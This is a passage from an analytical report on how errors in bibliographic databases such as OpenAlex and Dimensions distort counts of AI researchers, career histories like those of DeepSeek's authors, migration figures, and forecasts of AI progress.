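OpenAlex also often creates a new profile when a known researcher publishes again. Porter took researchers with reliable profiles in Dimensions and followed the papers added to those profiles over a year. OpenAlex assigned only 79% of these papers to the same researcher, and most of the rest were in recently created profiles. An OpenAlex count of researchers who first published in 2026 would include some who had been publishing for years, which could make a field seem to attract more newcomers than it does.

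These comparisons may favour Dimensions. Porter's employer owns both Dimensions and the software in which the institutions keep their records, and researchers at some institutions can use their Dimensions profiles to add papers to those records. OpenAlex has no such role. However, OpenAlex split more researchers than Dimensions at each of the 30 institutions, so the difference probably isn't due to a few unusual records.

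Porter's results don't show how well OpenAlex handles Chinese names, because all but two of the institutions are in mainly English-speaking research systems and Porter doesn't divide the results by name origin. The closest evidence concerns 1,703 people whom OpenAlex seemed to have confused with a co-author, usually one with the same surname. OpenAlex credited these people with an average of 647 works each, compared with 91 for everyone else, and their institutions confirmed only 36.4% of these works.

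### The trouble with testing against ORCID

Researchers maintain their own ORCID records, so evaluators often treat these records as correct when testing author profiles. But people who register may differ from those who don't. *ORCID-linked labeled data for evaluating author name disambiguation at scale* (Kim and Owen-Smith, 2021) linked about 3 million author names on PubMed papers to ORCID records. Hispanic names made up 14.2% of the linked names but only 6.8% of all names in the Author-ity data. Chinese, Japanese and Korean names were under-represented, as were large groups of people with the same surname and first initial, whose members are the hardest to tell apart.

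Such a test can also miss mergers altogether. Suppose a profile combines ten papers by a Wei Zhang who has an ORCID iD with ten by another Wei Zhang who doesn't. If the test includes only papers with an ORCID iD, it covers only the first ten and gives the profile 100% precision, although the true figure is 50%. If a quarter of researchers had registered, and registration were unrelated to who gets merged, the test could detect only one in sixteen mergers of two people, because both would have to be registered.

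OpenAlex's repairs have the same limitation. OpenAlex found the 3.2 million merged profiles by looking for conflicting ORCID iDs, so it would have missed a profile that combined several people without iDs. The repairs have probably helped least in groups where few people have iDs, and these groups may include many researchers with Chinese names.

Using ORCID as a benchmark can also favour one database over another. Porter selected researchers whose ORCID record and Dimensions profile had the same number of papers, then checked their OpenAlex profiles, of which 39.2% had too many papers and 23.3% had too few. In the reverse test, which selected researchers whose ORCID and OpenAlex counts agreed, 12.9% of Dimensions profiles had too many papers and 9.9% had too few. This suggests that OpenAlex merges more people into shared profiles. However, Dimensions agrees with ORCID partly because it uses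 ORCID records to build its profiles, whereas OpenAlex doesn't take data directly from them.

National registers avoid some of these problems. Kim and Owen-Smith describe an evaluation of Scopus profiles that used a Japanese database of research grants, in which each funded researcher has a number and a verified list of papers. The evaluation covered 75,405 Japanese names on 573,338 papers. Researchers have used Italian and Dutch registers in the same way. But funded researchers aren't typical either, and success with Japanese names wouldn't show that Scopus can distinguish researchers who share a Chinese name.

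### Errors by name origin

Even with these flaws, the ORCID data show large differences in precision between methods. Kim and Owen-Smith compared Author-ity with two simple rules. Treating everyone with the same surname and first initial as one person gave a precision of 0.84, and using all initials raised it to 0.93. Author-ity's precision was above 0.99 for every name origin, and its improvement over the simple rules was especially large for Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Indian and Hispanic names.

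Author-ity's recall was less even, with lower rates for Chinese, Korean, Japanese and English names than for French, Italian or Dutch ones. As with the NLM's system, setting a stricter standard for merging records leads to more researchers being split across several profiles. Chinese researchers would therefore look too few and too productive under the initials rule, but could look too numerous under an algorithm with a strict standard. Correcting a headcount requires knowing which algorithm produced it.

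Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, compared 900 researchers from each of China, the United States and Europe. All had been the corresponding author of a paper in a leading journal between 2019 and 2023. They used a language model with web search to determine which papers belonged to each researcher. OpenAlex had split the records of 87 Chinese researchers and 54 Americans across multiple profiles. Clarivate, which owns Web of Science, had done the same for 147 Chinese researchers and 104 Americans.

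The evidence on merging is less clear. Zhao and Chen found 40 Clarivate profiles shared by several people in the Chinese sample and 5 in the American one, which fits the idea that Chinese names cause more mergers. But they found 171 in the European sample, which they don't explain. For OpenAlex, they report only that precision was "not high" in any of the three regions.

Their test probably understates the difficulty with Chinese names. It excluded names with more than three email addresses, which would have removed the most common names. Of the remaining email addresses that needed checking, 69% belonged to Chinese authors.

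Zhao and Chen also report that OpenAlex's recall exceeded 90% in information science and electronics, the field closest to AI. This figure is probably too high, because their preferred method counts any of a researcher's papers that OpenAlex contains, even those missing from the researcher's profile. With that method, they found papers for 851 of the 900 Chinese researchers. When they looked only at papers in the researchers' profiles, they found matches for 657.

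This evidence is not enough to correct a headcount of Chinese AI researchers. The correction would need separate merging and splitting rates for each country, measured in a test that includes the most common names and people without an ORCID iD.

### Language models and the WhoIsWho benchmark

Newer methods use language models to judge whether a paper fits an author's other work. *LEAD* (2025) gives the open model Llama 3.1 a list of candidate Scopus profiles, with each person's affiliations and a selection of their papers, and prompts it to choose among them. The paper compares the results when the model is given only keywords, keywords and titles, or keywords, titles and abstracts.

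Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Source Reasoning-based Correction for Author Name Disambiguation*, look for errors by comparing AMiner, an academic search service, with Microsoft Academic Graph. The two databases differ on about 10% of the links between papers and authors in WhoIsWho, a benchmark for author name disambiguation. For example, AMiner credited three papers to Quanquan Gu at the University of California, Los Angeles, but Microsoft Academic Graph credited one of them to a Quanquan Gu at Zhejiang University. That paper was in a very different field from the other two, so a different Quanquan Gu probably wrote it.

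Their system, CrossND, first uses a language model to remove papers that don't fit an author's profile. The model then scores how well each disputed paper matches the remaining papers. Next, the system measures how similar the two databases' profiles are. If one profile has 50 papers, the other has 40 and they share 36, the overlap is 72% of the first and 90% of the second, and CrossND uses the lower figure.

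The system combines these numbers with a rule much like the one Author-ity uses for triplets of papers. If the paper matches the second database's profile with a score of 0.9, and the two profiles have a similarity of 0.72, its match with the first profile should score at least 0.9 + 0.72 − 1 = 0.62. In practice, CrossND replaces the 1 with an adjustable margin. It uses the rule to train a smaller model, which learns to give lower scores to links that conflict with the other database.

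CrossND was more accurate than 17 other methods, and AMiner uses it to help people check disputed papers. It could be especially useful for common Chinese names, because it doesn't need an ORCID iD. But if both databases have merged the same two people's profiles, comparing the databases won't reveal the error. OpenAlex started from the data in Microsoft Academic Graph, so the two may share many such errors.

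## Career histories in reports on AI talent

Some reports on AI talent try to show where researchers trained and where they moved afterwards. To do this from bibliographic data, an analyst needs the right papers for each person and the right employer on each paper. A single error in either can produce a false career history.

### How one paper creates a move abroad

OpenAlex lists the institutions on an author's papers and the years of those papers. An analyst's script can put the institutions in order, look up each one's country and treat any change of country as a move. Suppose Wei Zhang of Nanjing published papers there in 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2022 and has never worked anywhere else. OpenAlex then adds one paper by a different Wei Zhang, in Boston, to his profile. The year of that paper determines which moves the script records.

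| Year of the wrong paper | Apparent career | How an analyst might read it |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | United States → China | Trained in America, then left |
| 2020 | China → United States → China | Spent a year in America and returned |
| 2024 | China → United States | Emigrated and stayed |

A false match can do the same without any namesake, if the matcher links one of his Nanjing addresses to an American organisation.

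These errors don't cancel out as they often do in a country's share of papers. A wrong paper can add a country to someone's career, but no number of correct papers will remove it. If a fraction e of the papers in each profile wrongly shows an American employer, and the errors are independent, someone with n papers who has never worked in the United States will appear to have done so with probability

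1 − (1 − e)^n

If 1% of the papers in a database are assigned to the wrong person, and the errors are independent, the chance that a career history includes at least one wrong paper is about 10% for someone with 10 papers and 45% for someone with 60. The same error rate would change a country's share of papers by at most one percentage point. Errors are often not independent, because a namesake's papers tend to be added to someone's record as a group. Fewer career histories would then contain errors, but the false part of each would be longer.

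Real moves can also be missing from the database. A master's degree abroad does not appear if the student published nothing there, and neither does a visit if the paper's affiliation was lost.

### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the AI industry in January 2025 with R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), published by Stanford's Hoover Institution and Stanford HAI, traced the careers of the people behind it. In February 2025, Zegart and Johnston searched OpenAlex for the 223 people credited as authors on five DeepSeek papers. They found profiles for 211 of them, and 201 of the profiles listed at least one institution.

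Of these 201 people, 197 had at least one Chinese affiliation, and 111 had never had an affiliation outside China. Forty-nine had been affiliated with an American institution, 31 of them for just one year. Zegart and Johnston concluded that China can now train leading AI researchers by itself, and that the United States trains others who take their skills home.

The study compared and combined the author lists from different versions of the R1 paper, but it doesn't describe checking that each OpenAlex profile belonged to the right person. A Hoover Institution newsletter nevertheless describes the 201 as researchers whose experience the study could identify "with confidence".

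Some of the American employers look wrong. Ten of the 65 are hospitals, medical centres or drug companies, including Pfizer and Boston Children's Hospital. A few could be real, since medical AI is a large field. DeepSeek authors seem less likely to have worked for ORCID or for Creative Commons, which writes copyright licences. Both names often appear in the small print of a paper, so software may have mistaken them for employers. The list also includes Northeastern University in Boston, which shares its English name with a university in Shenyang, China.

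Fifteen authors had a current American affiliation, although they had just written papers for DeepSeek, a company in China. Some may have left the company or held two posts, but merged profiles would produce the same result.

### A check by hand

Ryan Allen, who studies higher education, looked up some of the same people on their personal websites, LinkedIn pages and other profiles. College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?* lists the degrees Allen found. For several people, those degrees are hard to reconcile with the careers in OpenAlex.

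| Author | Career according to Zegart and Johnston | Degrees according to Allen |
|---|---|---|
| Zhenda Xie | Eight years at UCLA and Optica, an American optics society | University of Science and Technology of China; PhD, Tsinghua |
| Ruoyu Zhang | Began in the United States, moved to China | Two degrees from Peking University |
| Zhiyu Wu | Several moves between China and the United States | Two degrees from Peking University |
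| Daya Guo | China, UK, China, United States, UK, China | Two degrees from Sun Yat-sen University |
| Peiyi Wang | Moved from China to the United States and stayed | PhD, Peking University |
| Wenfeng Liang | Several moves between China and the United States | Two degrees from Zhejiang University |

Liang is DeepSeek's founder and chief executive. Guo did a joint PhD with Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, but OpenAlex placed Guo at Microsoft Research in the United Kingdom. The matcher may have linked Guo to the wrong branch of the company.

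Allen's list could miss a short stay in America, because degrees don't show every visit or job. Zijun Liu, a former DeepSeek researcher on the list, was a visiting student at Stanford while taking a PhD at Tsinghua. But eight years at UCLA and Optica would be difficult to fit around Xie's two Chinese degrees, and more likely belong to someone else with the same name.

The American careers also fit the pattern that wrong papers would produce. As many as 34 of the 49 authors with American ties have recorded paths that a single wrong paper can create: from China to America and back, from America to China, or from China to America to stay. The 31 one-year stays could be real visits, but one wrong paper would produce the same record.

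Merging might also partly explain the finding that the authors with American ties were the most accomplished. They had a median of 57 works, compared with 24 for all DeepSeek authors. At a 1% error rate, the formula gives someone with 57 papers a 44% chance of a false American tie, and someone with 24 papers a 21% chance.

The same problem affects Zegart and Johnston's claim that DeepSeek's team was more experienced than the press had assumed. They compared the team with the researchers credited in a report on OpenAI's o1 model, who had a median of 16 works. Since databases seem to merge Chinese names more often than most others, some of DeepSeek's apparent lead in experience may come from works by other people with the same names.

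### Which conclusions survive

Correcting false American ties would strengthen the study's main conclusion. If 15 of the 31 one-year stays never happened and those people had no other foreign affiliation, the number trained and employed only in China would rise from 111 to 126 (63% of the 201), and the number with American ties would fall from 49 to 34 (17%). China's ability to train such researchers at home would look greater and America's role in training them smaller.

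The conclusion that America fails to keep the people it trains is weaker, and the metadata is only one reason. People who studied in the United States and stayed there were unlikely to join DeepSeek, so a sample of DeepSeek authors mostly leaves them out. The sample can show that some researchers returned, but not what share of all Chinese researchers did.

The 22 authors whom Zegart and Johnston couldn't trace matter less in the 2025 study. The ten who had a profile but no affiliation averaged only 4.4 publications, so they were probably junior, and Zegart and Johnston argue that leaving them out makes little difference. Even if all 22 had worked abroad, the share of authors who had only ever been in China would still be 49.8%.

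The missing authors matter more in the Hoover Institution's June 2026 update. Johnston and Zegart added two newer papers, which brought the total to 356 authors, but 85 had no known affiliation. The ranges below show what each group's share would be if none or all of those 85 belonged to it.

| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
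| Only ever in China, share of known | 55.2% | 53.5% |
| Only ever in China, possible share of all | 49.8–59.6% | 40.7–64.6% |
| American tie, share of known | 24.4% | 29.5% |
| American tie, possible share of all | 22.0–31.8% | 22.5–46.3% |

According to the update, last year's findings still hold and most have become sharper. The claim that over half of the authors have never had an affiliation outside China now depends on who the missing 85 are. If, as seems likely, they are mostly recent Chinese graduates, the true share is above half.

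The update also allows a check on the data. In the 2025 study, 31 people had written all five papers, and in the 2026 update, 31 had written all seven. They must be the same people, because anyone who wrote all seven also wrote the first five. In the first study, 14 of the 28 with known affiliations had never worked outside China, compared with only 10 of the 31 in the update, so at least four people had gained a foreign affiliation. They could have taken posts abroad within the year, but OpenAlex was also rewritten during that time, and a change in their records is at least as plausible.

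Nobody seems to have published a check of all the profiles. Manually looking up the 80 authors with American ties would be a manageable start.

### Sampling conference authors

*The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from the think tank MacroPolo, follows fewer people but looks up their careers by hand. MacroPolo used authors with papers accepted at NeurIPS to represent roughly the top 20% of AI researchers. An early version (MacroPolo, 2019) recorded each author's country of origin, country of graduate school and current affiliation. According to *Mapping AI's Talent Pipeline*, the first tracker, released in 2020, randomly sampled NeurIPS 2019 authors and found that over half of those educated in China went to the United States for graduate school or work.

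That is more than twice the share of DeepSeek authors with an American tie. The two results don't conflict, because the first covers Chinese-educated authors at an international conference and the second covers the staff of a company that recruits mainly in China.

Someone who reads a researcher's CV can see that a paper on optics belongs to a namesake, and a career recorded at only three fixed points has no place for a false one-year visit. But this approach limits the sample size. Suppose 10% of a group has worked in America. If an analyst checks 400 people chosen at random, the result will usually fall between 7% and 13%. A database that covers everyone but falsely links 15% of those who haven't worked in America to the country will give 23.5%, and adding more people won't bring that figure closer to 10%.

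Searching by hand also leaves people out. Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek and AI Innovation*, found the education of only 22 of the 31 researchers sampled (71%), while OpenAlex had affiliations for 90% of authors in Zegart and Johnston's study. People with personal websites may differ from those without. Career histories collected by hand also go out of date unless someone repeats the search.

The choice of conference introduces another bias. The Economist points out that Chinese academics may have stronger reasons to present at NeurIPS, because promotion often depends on such papers, while leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive company laboratories. The conference also grew from 1,428 accepted papers in 2019 to 2,671 in 2022, and its acceptance rate rose from 21.6% to 25.6%. A country's share of authors could therefore change between the two trackers even if no researcher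 moved to another country.

A later study of AI researchers of Chinese origin, from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025), finds that the United States has kept the top researchers who were already there. It also finds that talented researchers increasingly appear to be staying in China from the start, though the data on this are limited. This supports Zegart and Johnston's view that China is becoming more independent, but not their concern that the United States can't keep the people it trains.

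### The reported 89% fall in moves to the United States

*Research and Development*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. The data come from Zeki, a British company that follows 658,000 people in 21 countries, not including China. Zeki selects people who have contributed to AI research, datasets or models, and gets their career histories from public web pages and commercial suppliers.

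The chapter's mobility chart shows net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. Stanford HAI puts this chart beside the 89% claim on its website. If the claim comes from the chart, it describes a fall in net flow, not in the number of people moving to America. For example, if 1,000 people arrive and 750 leave in one year, and 900 arrive and 872 leave in a later one, net flow falls by 89%, from 250 to 28, while arrivals fall by only 10%.

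The American net flow was 26.0 in 2025. An 89% fall since 2017 implies a value of about 236 for that year, and an 80% fall since 2024 implies about 130. The flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022, so it must have risen after 2017 before it fell. By these figures, about half of the decline since 2017 came in the last year, not 80% as The Next Web reported.

The numbers of people are also small. The values are 12-month averages, apparently of monthly counts, so a net flow of 26.0 represents a gain of 312 people in a year. Zeki places 220,520 people in the United States. Mislocating one in 700 of them could produce an error as large as the whole net flow if all the mistakes went in the same direction.

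The net flows of the 21 countries in 2025 add up to 0.33, or four people in a year. Each move between two of these countries adds one person to one and subtracts one from the other, so a total this close to zero suggests that Zeki counts almost no other moves. If so, the figures leave out people who move to America from China or any other country that Zeki doesn't cover.

### Carrying a residence forward

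Zeki must also decide where people live when their online profiles are out of date. According to Stanford HAI, if someone's latest job has no end date, or their profile hasn't changed recently, Zeki carries their last known residence forward to 2025. Suppose an engineer moves from Toronto to Seattle in September 2025 but doesn't update her profile until the following March. If Zeki collected its data in January, it would still count her in Canada. After she updated her profile, Zeki could add the move to its 2025 figures.

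This method keeps people in the data when they don't update their profiles, but it can miss recent moves. If it misses the same share of arrivals and departures, it reduces the measured net flow by that share. The following table shows how the result for 2025 would change, assuming the figures for earlier years are complete.

| Share of 2025 moves recorded | True net flow | Fall since 2017 | Fall since 2024 |
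|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26 | 89% | 80% |
| 50% | 52 | 78% | 60% |
| 20% | 130 | 45% | 0% |

Late updates could explain the whole fall since 2024 only if four out of five moves were missing from the data. That seems unlikely for a full year of data, since people who moved in January had many months to update their profiles. Late updates do quite plausibly explain part of the fall.

The bias could also go the other way. Stanford HAI notes that people are especially slow to update their profiles after layoffs and career breaks. If many of those leaving America had lost their jobs, while most arrivals had a new job to announce, departures would be missing more often than arrivals. The true net flow could then be below 26, or even negative.

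Stanford HAI presents the 12-month averaging as another way to handle late updates. Averaging smooths the line, but it can't add moves that nobody has reported yet.

If late profile updates hide recent arrivals, early figures should rise as profiles catch up. An earlier Zeki report allows a rough test. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025) describes Zeki's April 2025 finding that arrivals and departures had reached the "break even" point, and the AI Index's later data show a positive flow for 2025 as a whole. That rise is consistent with late updates, but the earlier report covered about 800,000 people in 115 countries, so the difference could come from the change in coverage.

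The Carnegie study and BCG's *Top Talent Tracker, Q2 2026* (2026) both support the direction of the trend. The BCG report indicates that the mobility of top talent has cooled, although BCG has changed its method and recalculated its figures for 2024 and 2025. The decline in America's net gain of AI researchers is therefore probably real, but the 89% figure is a poor guide to how many fewer are arriving. Comparing Zeki's figures for the same months in successive releases would show how much late updates change them, but neither Zeki nor Stanford HAI seems to have published such a comparison.

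## How the errors enter forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress often start from counts of papers or researchers. If a database has the same errors every year, the counts are wrong but their trend may still be right. A forecaster can mistake a change in the errors for a real change in the number of papers or researchers.

### Extending a country's trend

In *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, Cady and Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence forecast in 2019 when China would pass the United States in highly cited AI papers. They used data from Microsoft Academic Graph, in which the United States had a 29% share of the most-cited 10% of AI papers in 2018 and China had 26.5%. They fitted straight lines to the last five years of each country's share and extended them until they crossed. The lines crossed in early 2020 for the most-cited 10% and in 2025 for the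 most-cited 1%.

These dates are sensitive to small errors. The 2.5-point gap was closing by roughly 1.5 points a year, so a one-point error in either country's share would move the first date by about eight months. Cady and Etzioni noticed that Microsoft's Beijing laboratory was missing from their list of top Chinese institutions and suspected a defect in the data. Their rule of treating any institution with a .com website as American could also explain the omission.

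The first forecast was probably no more than two years early. CSET found that China and the United States had equal numbers of papers in the most-cited 5% by 2019, and Poleg puts China ahead in the most-cited 10% by 2022. The forecast date for the top 1% was less precise. According to PYMNTS's *China Sneaks Up On US In AI Research Race*, Etzioni told the Wall Street Journal that the date looked like 2022 or 2023 and described the method as "Just projecting the line".

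Extrapolating from years in which coverage changed can produce much larger errors. In *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, China's share rises from 18.3% in 2005 to 28.7% in 2010. Extending a straight line through these two figures gives 39% for 2015, but the recorded share was 17.0%. The papers from CNKI had inflated both earlier figures. With the corrected shares of about 7% and 12%, the same method would have predicted 17%, although the close match is partly luck.

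Statistical tests can find the date of a break in a trend but not its cause. Hung used the Chow test, which checks whether separate lines before and after a given year fit the data much better than a single line. Besides the 2012 break for China, the EU and India, the test found one in 2006 for the United States and Japan. Hung interprets the 2006 break as the start of a lasting decline.

The break in the American share may be real, because removing the CNKI papers would still leave a fall from about 26% in 2005 to 18% in 2010. But the decline didn't continue, and the American share was 18.5% in 2020.

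Gaps in recent affiliation data create the same risk for forecasts made now. Suppose a country writes 30% of the world's AI papers every year. A database records a country for 80% of all papers in the first three years and 60% in the next two, and the forecaster includes the papers with no recorded country in the total. The country's recorded shares are then 24%, 24%, 24%, 18% and 18%. A straight line fitted to these shares falls by 1.8 percentage points a year and reaches 9% five years after the last observation, although the country's true share has stayed at 30%.

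A forecaster who knows when coverage changed can allow the line to drop in that year, which gives a slope of zero in this example. But a real fall in the country's output that year would produce the same data, so the forecaster needs evidence from outside the series to tell which happened.

### Researchers as an input to progress

Some forecasts use the number of researchers to predict how fast technology will improve. They often rely on an equation from growth economics, the research production function:

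growth of A = θ·L^λ·A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, such as how efficiently software uses computing power, and L is research effort. The constant θ sets the overall speed. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75, so 100 times the research effort makes progress only about 30 times faster, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as technology advances.

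If A and L both grow at steady rates, the right-hand side of the equation must stay constant. This requires λ times the growth of L to equal β times the growth of A, so

r = λ/β = growth of A / growth of L

The ratio r is the return to research effort. If r is 1.5, a lasting 10% increase in effort eventually improves technology by about 15%. In the simplest forecasts in which AI systems do the research themselves, L grows in step with A, and progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

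*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimated r for four areas of software. It measured L by the number of unique authors in OpenAlex with papers on each subject. The table gives its estimates and the continuously compounded growth rate in authors that its figures imply.

| Area | Time for efficiency to double | Implied growth in authors per year | r from dividing growth rates | r from a fuller statistical model (90% range) |
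|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 64% | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 46% | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) |
| SAT solvers (logic problems) | 2 years | 8.3% | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) |
| Linear programming (optimisation) | 6.3 years | 7.3% | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) |

A constant percentage error in the number of authors doesn't affect r. If OpenAlex always had 1.1 profiles per person, L would be 10% too high every year, but its growth rate would be correct.

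A changing error does affect r. Suppose the database splits more people's work across several profiles, so that the number of profiles per person rises from 1.05 to 1.15 over ten years. Measured growth is then about 0.9 percentage points a year too high. If true growth is 10%, the analyst divides by 10.9 instead of 10, and the estimate of r is about 8% too low. The same drift would lower the simple estimate for linear programming by about 12%, but only by 1.4% for computer vision, where the number of authors grew much faster.

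Merging has the opposite effect. If a database merges the records of a growing share of researchers, as could happen when more people with common Chinese names publish, its author count grows too slowly and the estimate of r is too high.

The size of either effect depends on how the analyst counts. Splitting a person's early and late papers between two profiles doesn't affect yearly counts, but it makes that person count twice over a whole career. Nobody seems to have measured how the number of profiles per AI researcher has changed over time.

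The error can also cancel out in the final forecast. Suppose the true r is 1.5 and true growth in researchers is 10%, so technology improves by 15% a year. An analyst who estimates r at 1.375 and projects the same inflated growth of 10.9% also forecasts 15%. The forecast goes wrong if the analyst applies that r to growth in something else, such as a laboratory's payroll or the number of AI systems doing research.

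Errors in author profiles probably matter much less than the choice of what to count. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted only people whose papers OpenAlex tagged with both "computer vision" and "deep learning". Many of these people had presumably worked on older methods, so they weren't new to the field. If the relevant group had grown by 30% a year instead of 64%, r would be about 3. Erdil and colleagues warn that their results are sensitive to this choice and that they have too little data to test which measure is best.

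### Experience, staff and computing power

Forecasters can also use author records to measure experience. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) used publication data to estimate the skill of the teams behind 151 deep learning models, then compared the contributions of skill and computing power. They concluded that research using deep learning would be roughly five times as capital-intensive as current US science and engineering research.

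Merged profiles could have biased this result, because they make some teams look more experienced than they are. Random errors in a measure of skill usually make skill seem less important, which could make computing power seem more important. But if errors caused a tenth of the variation in measured skill, the estimated effect of skill would typically shrink by about a tenth, which is far too little to explain a fivefold difference.

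Later work has mostly moved away from author records. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) measures L by the number of people employed in occupations relevant to AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses staff numbers and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

Staff numbers don't depend on author profiles, but their errors can also drift over time. The figures Whitfill and Wu use don't separate researchers and engineers from product and operations staff. They note that their results are unbiased if the ratio between the two groups stays constant. If researchers and engineers fell from 60% to 40% of staff over ten years, total headcount would overstate the growth in their number by about 4 percentage points a year, more than four times the error from splitting in the earlier example.

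Whitfill and Wu's data on computing power are also rough, because they assume that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. From 27 observations, they estimate in one version of their model that researchers can easily replace computing power, and in another that they can hardly replace it at all. The second version measures computing power by how many experiments it can run at close to the scale of the largest models. This disagreement matters far more to a forecast than an 8% error in r, because if researchers can't replace computing power, a shortage of it could hold back progress however many AI researchers there are.

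The newest models include still more inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds data and separates the computing power used for experiments from the computing power used to run AI systems. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour can replace human labour in research. Whitfill and Wu add a company's human staff to the number of AI researchers it could run. A count of human authors would leave out the AI researchers in L, so it becomes a worse measure of research effort as AI does more of the work.

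### Questions settled by a database

Forecasting platforms ask people to estimate the probability of future events, and some of their questions depend directly on publication data. CSET's Foretell project collected such forecasts to inform policymakers (Page, Aiken and Murdick, *Future Indices*, 2020). Foretell's questions are now in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive.

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of U.S. AI publications will have a Chinese co-author* (2020) asked about papers from 2021 and used the Dimensions database. Forecasters gave the highest probability, 44%, to an answer of 17–19%. The platform resolved the question at 15–17%, to which they had given 21%.

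Missing affiliations could change the answer to a question like this. If the true figure were 18%, but Dimensions lacked the Chinese affiliation for a tenth of the joint papers, the recorded figure would be 16.2% and a different answer would be scored as correct. There is no evidence that this happened. A paper with no affiliations at all wouldn't have the same effect, because it would drop out of the American total too.

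Revisions to the data are another risk. Forecasting on this question closed on 1 April 2021, but the platform didn't resolve it until 3 January 2022. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of U.S. AI publications will have a Chinese co-author* (2021), the page for the following year's question, warned that past values on its chart could change if the vendor updated the data.

Suppose the chart shows 18% and a forecaster, expecting no change, gives 80% to the 17–19% band and 20% to the next band up. The vendor then recovers some missing Chinese affiliations, which raises every year's figure by 1.5 percentage points. The forecaster was right to expect no real change, but the answer is now 19.5%. The forecast's Brier score, the sum of the squared errors in its probabilities, is therefore 1.28 instead of 0.08 (lower is better).

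In the sample that Jahn studied, the number of 2023 articles with a recorded institution fell by 11% between two copies of OpenAlex. If a forecasting question doesn't specify which version to use, someone could defend the figure from either copy as the answer.

A database can also disappear before a question is resolved. A 2021 question in the archive of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which cited Cady and Etzioni's forecast for 2025, was about the ratio of Chinese to American papers among the most-cited 1% of AI papers over the next three years. It used combined data from Dimensions, Web of Science and Microsoft Academic Graph. The ratio for 2021 was 0.92, close to the bottom of the band from 0.9 to 1, so losing just over 2% of the Chinese papers would have changed the winning answer.

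An administrator then voided the question for later years, explaining, "Dataset no longer available (for 2022 forward)". The RAND Forecasting Initiative doesn't specify which of the three sources was lost, but the timing fits the end of Microsoft Academic Graph. The ratio of 0.92 suggests China might pass the United States well before 2025, but the platform could no longer check this with the same data.

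Nobody seems to have documented a case in which revisions to a bibliographic database caused a dispute over a forecasting question. The closest precedent involves job advertisements. According to *csetforetell questions*, a list of questions from the forecasting platform Foretell, the platform voided one about remote work because the historical data it had shown to forecasters contained an error.

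### Do paper counts still matter?

Many forecasters now give more weight to models, computing power and spending. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes AI progress as "dominated by scale", and Epoch's database tracks more than 3,700 models. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, uses public leaderboards of AI models to judge its prediction about a Chinese lead. These measures avoid the errors in bibliographic records, cover companies that publish little of their research, and are closer to what most forecasters want to predict.

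Papers are a poor guide to the timing of AI progress, though they may be a leading indicator, as Hung argues, because they show new research directions and supply knowledge for later technology. By Cady and Etzioni's count, which included papers in Chinese, China passed the United States in AI papers in 2006. The State of AI Report cites the 2026 AI Index for the conclusion that the performance gap between the two countries' models has effectively closed. A forecaster who expected Chinese models to catch up soon after Chinese papers did would have been wrong by many years.

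Publication data remain useful where other measures are scarce, as in the many countries that produce too few notable models for a forecaster to fit a trend. They also show who works with whom, which a count of models or chips wouldn't reveal. CSET found that joint work between the United States and China made up 24% of each country's highly cited AI publications in 2019.

Papers can also show which topics are growing. ETO found that research on AI safety grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022, or about 33% a year, but still made up only 2% of AI research. Robotics research grew by 54% over the same period. These figures depend on which papers the database contains and how it classifies them. They don't use authors' countries or identities, so errors in affiliations and author profiles don't affect them.

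## Methods of correcting the records and the counts

Analysts who find errors in bibliographic metadata can correct the records or adjust only the totals. Correcting the records helps everyone who uses the database, but it requires knowing the correct information for each paper. Adjusting the totals requires only a good estimate of how often the records are wrong.

### Repairs at the source

The best place to correct an affiliation is the publisher's deposit with Crossref, because other databases can then pick up the correction. Outsiders, including universities, have to ask the publisher to make the change. Organisers of the Collaborative Metadata Enrichment Taskforce (COMET), a group that wants to open up this process, explained to Johnson that whoever creates a DOI supplies its metadata.

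Publishers could prevent many errors by attaching ROR identifiers when authors submit a paper, as the journal eLife does. But Crossref has received fewer than a million of these identifiers. It plans to add more with matching software, which could link about 95 million affiliations. In a test on 3,000 of them, the software's precision was 97.35%, which implies that about 2.5 million of the links would be wrong. The software also can't help if the publisher never deposited the affiliation. Participants at Crossref's roundtable suggested recording who supplied each affiliation and how, so that analysts could tell an identifier supplied by a publisher from one assigned by software.

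ORCID iDs help to identify authors, although OpenAlex estimates that about 5% of ORCID metadata is wrong. National registers can also help. *How to build an Open Science Monitor based on publications?* (2025) describes IdRef, a French register of people that covers researchers in France quite well. The French research portal scanR uses IdRef to identify authors, most of whom have no ORCID iD.

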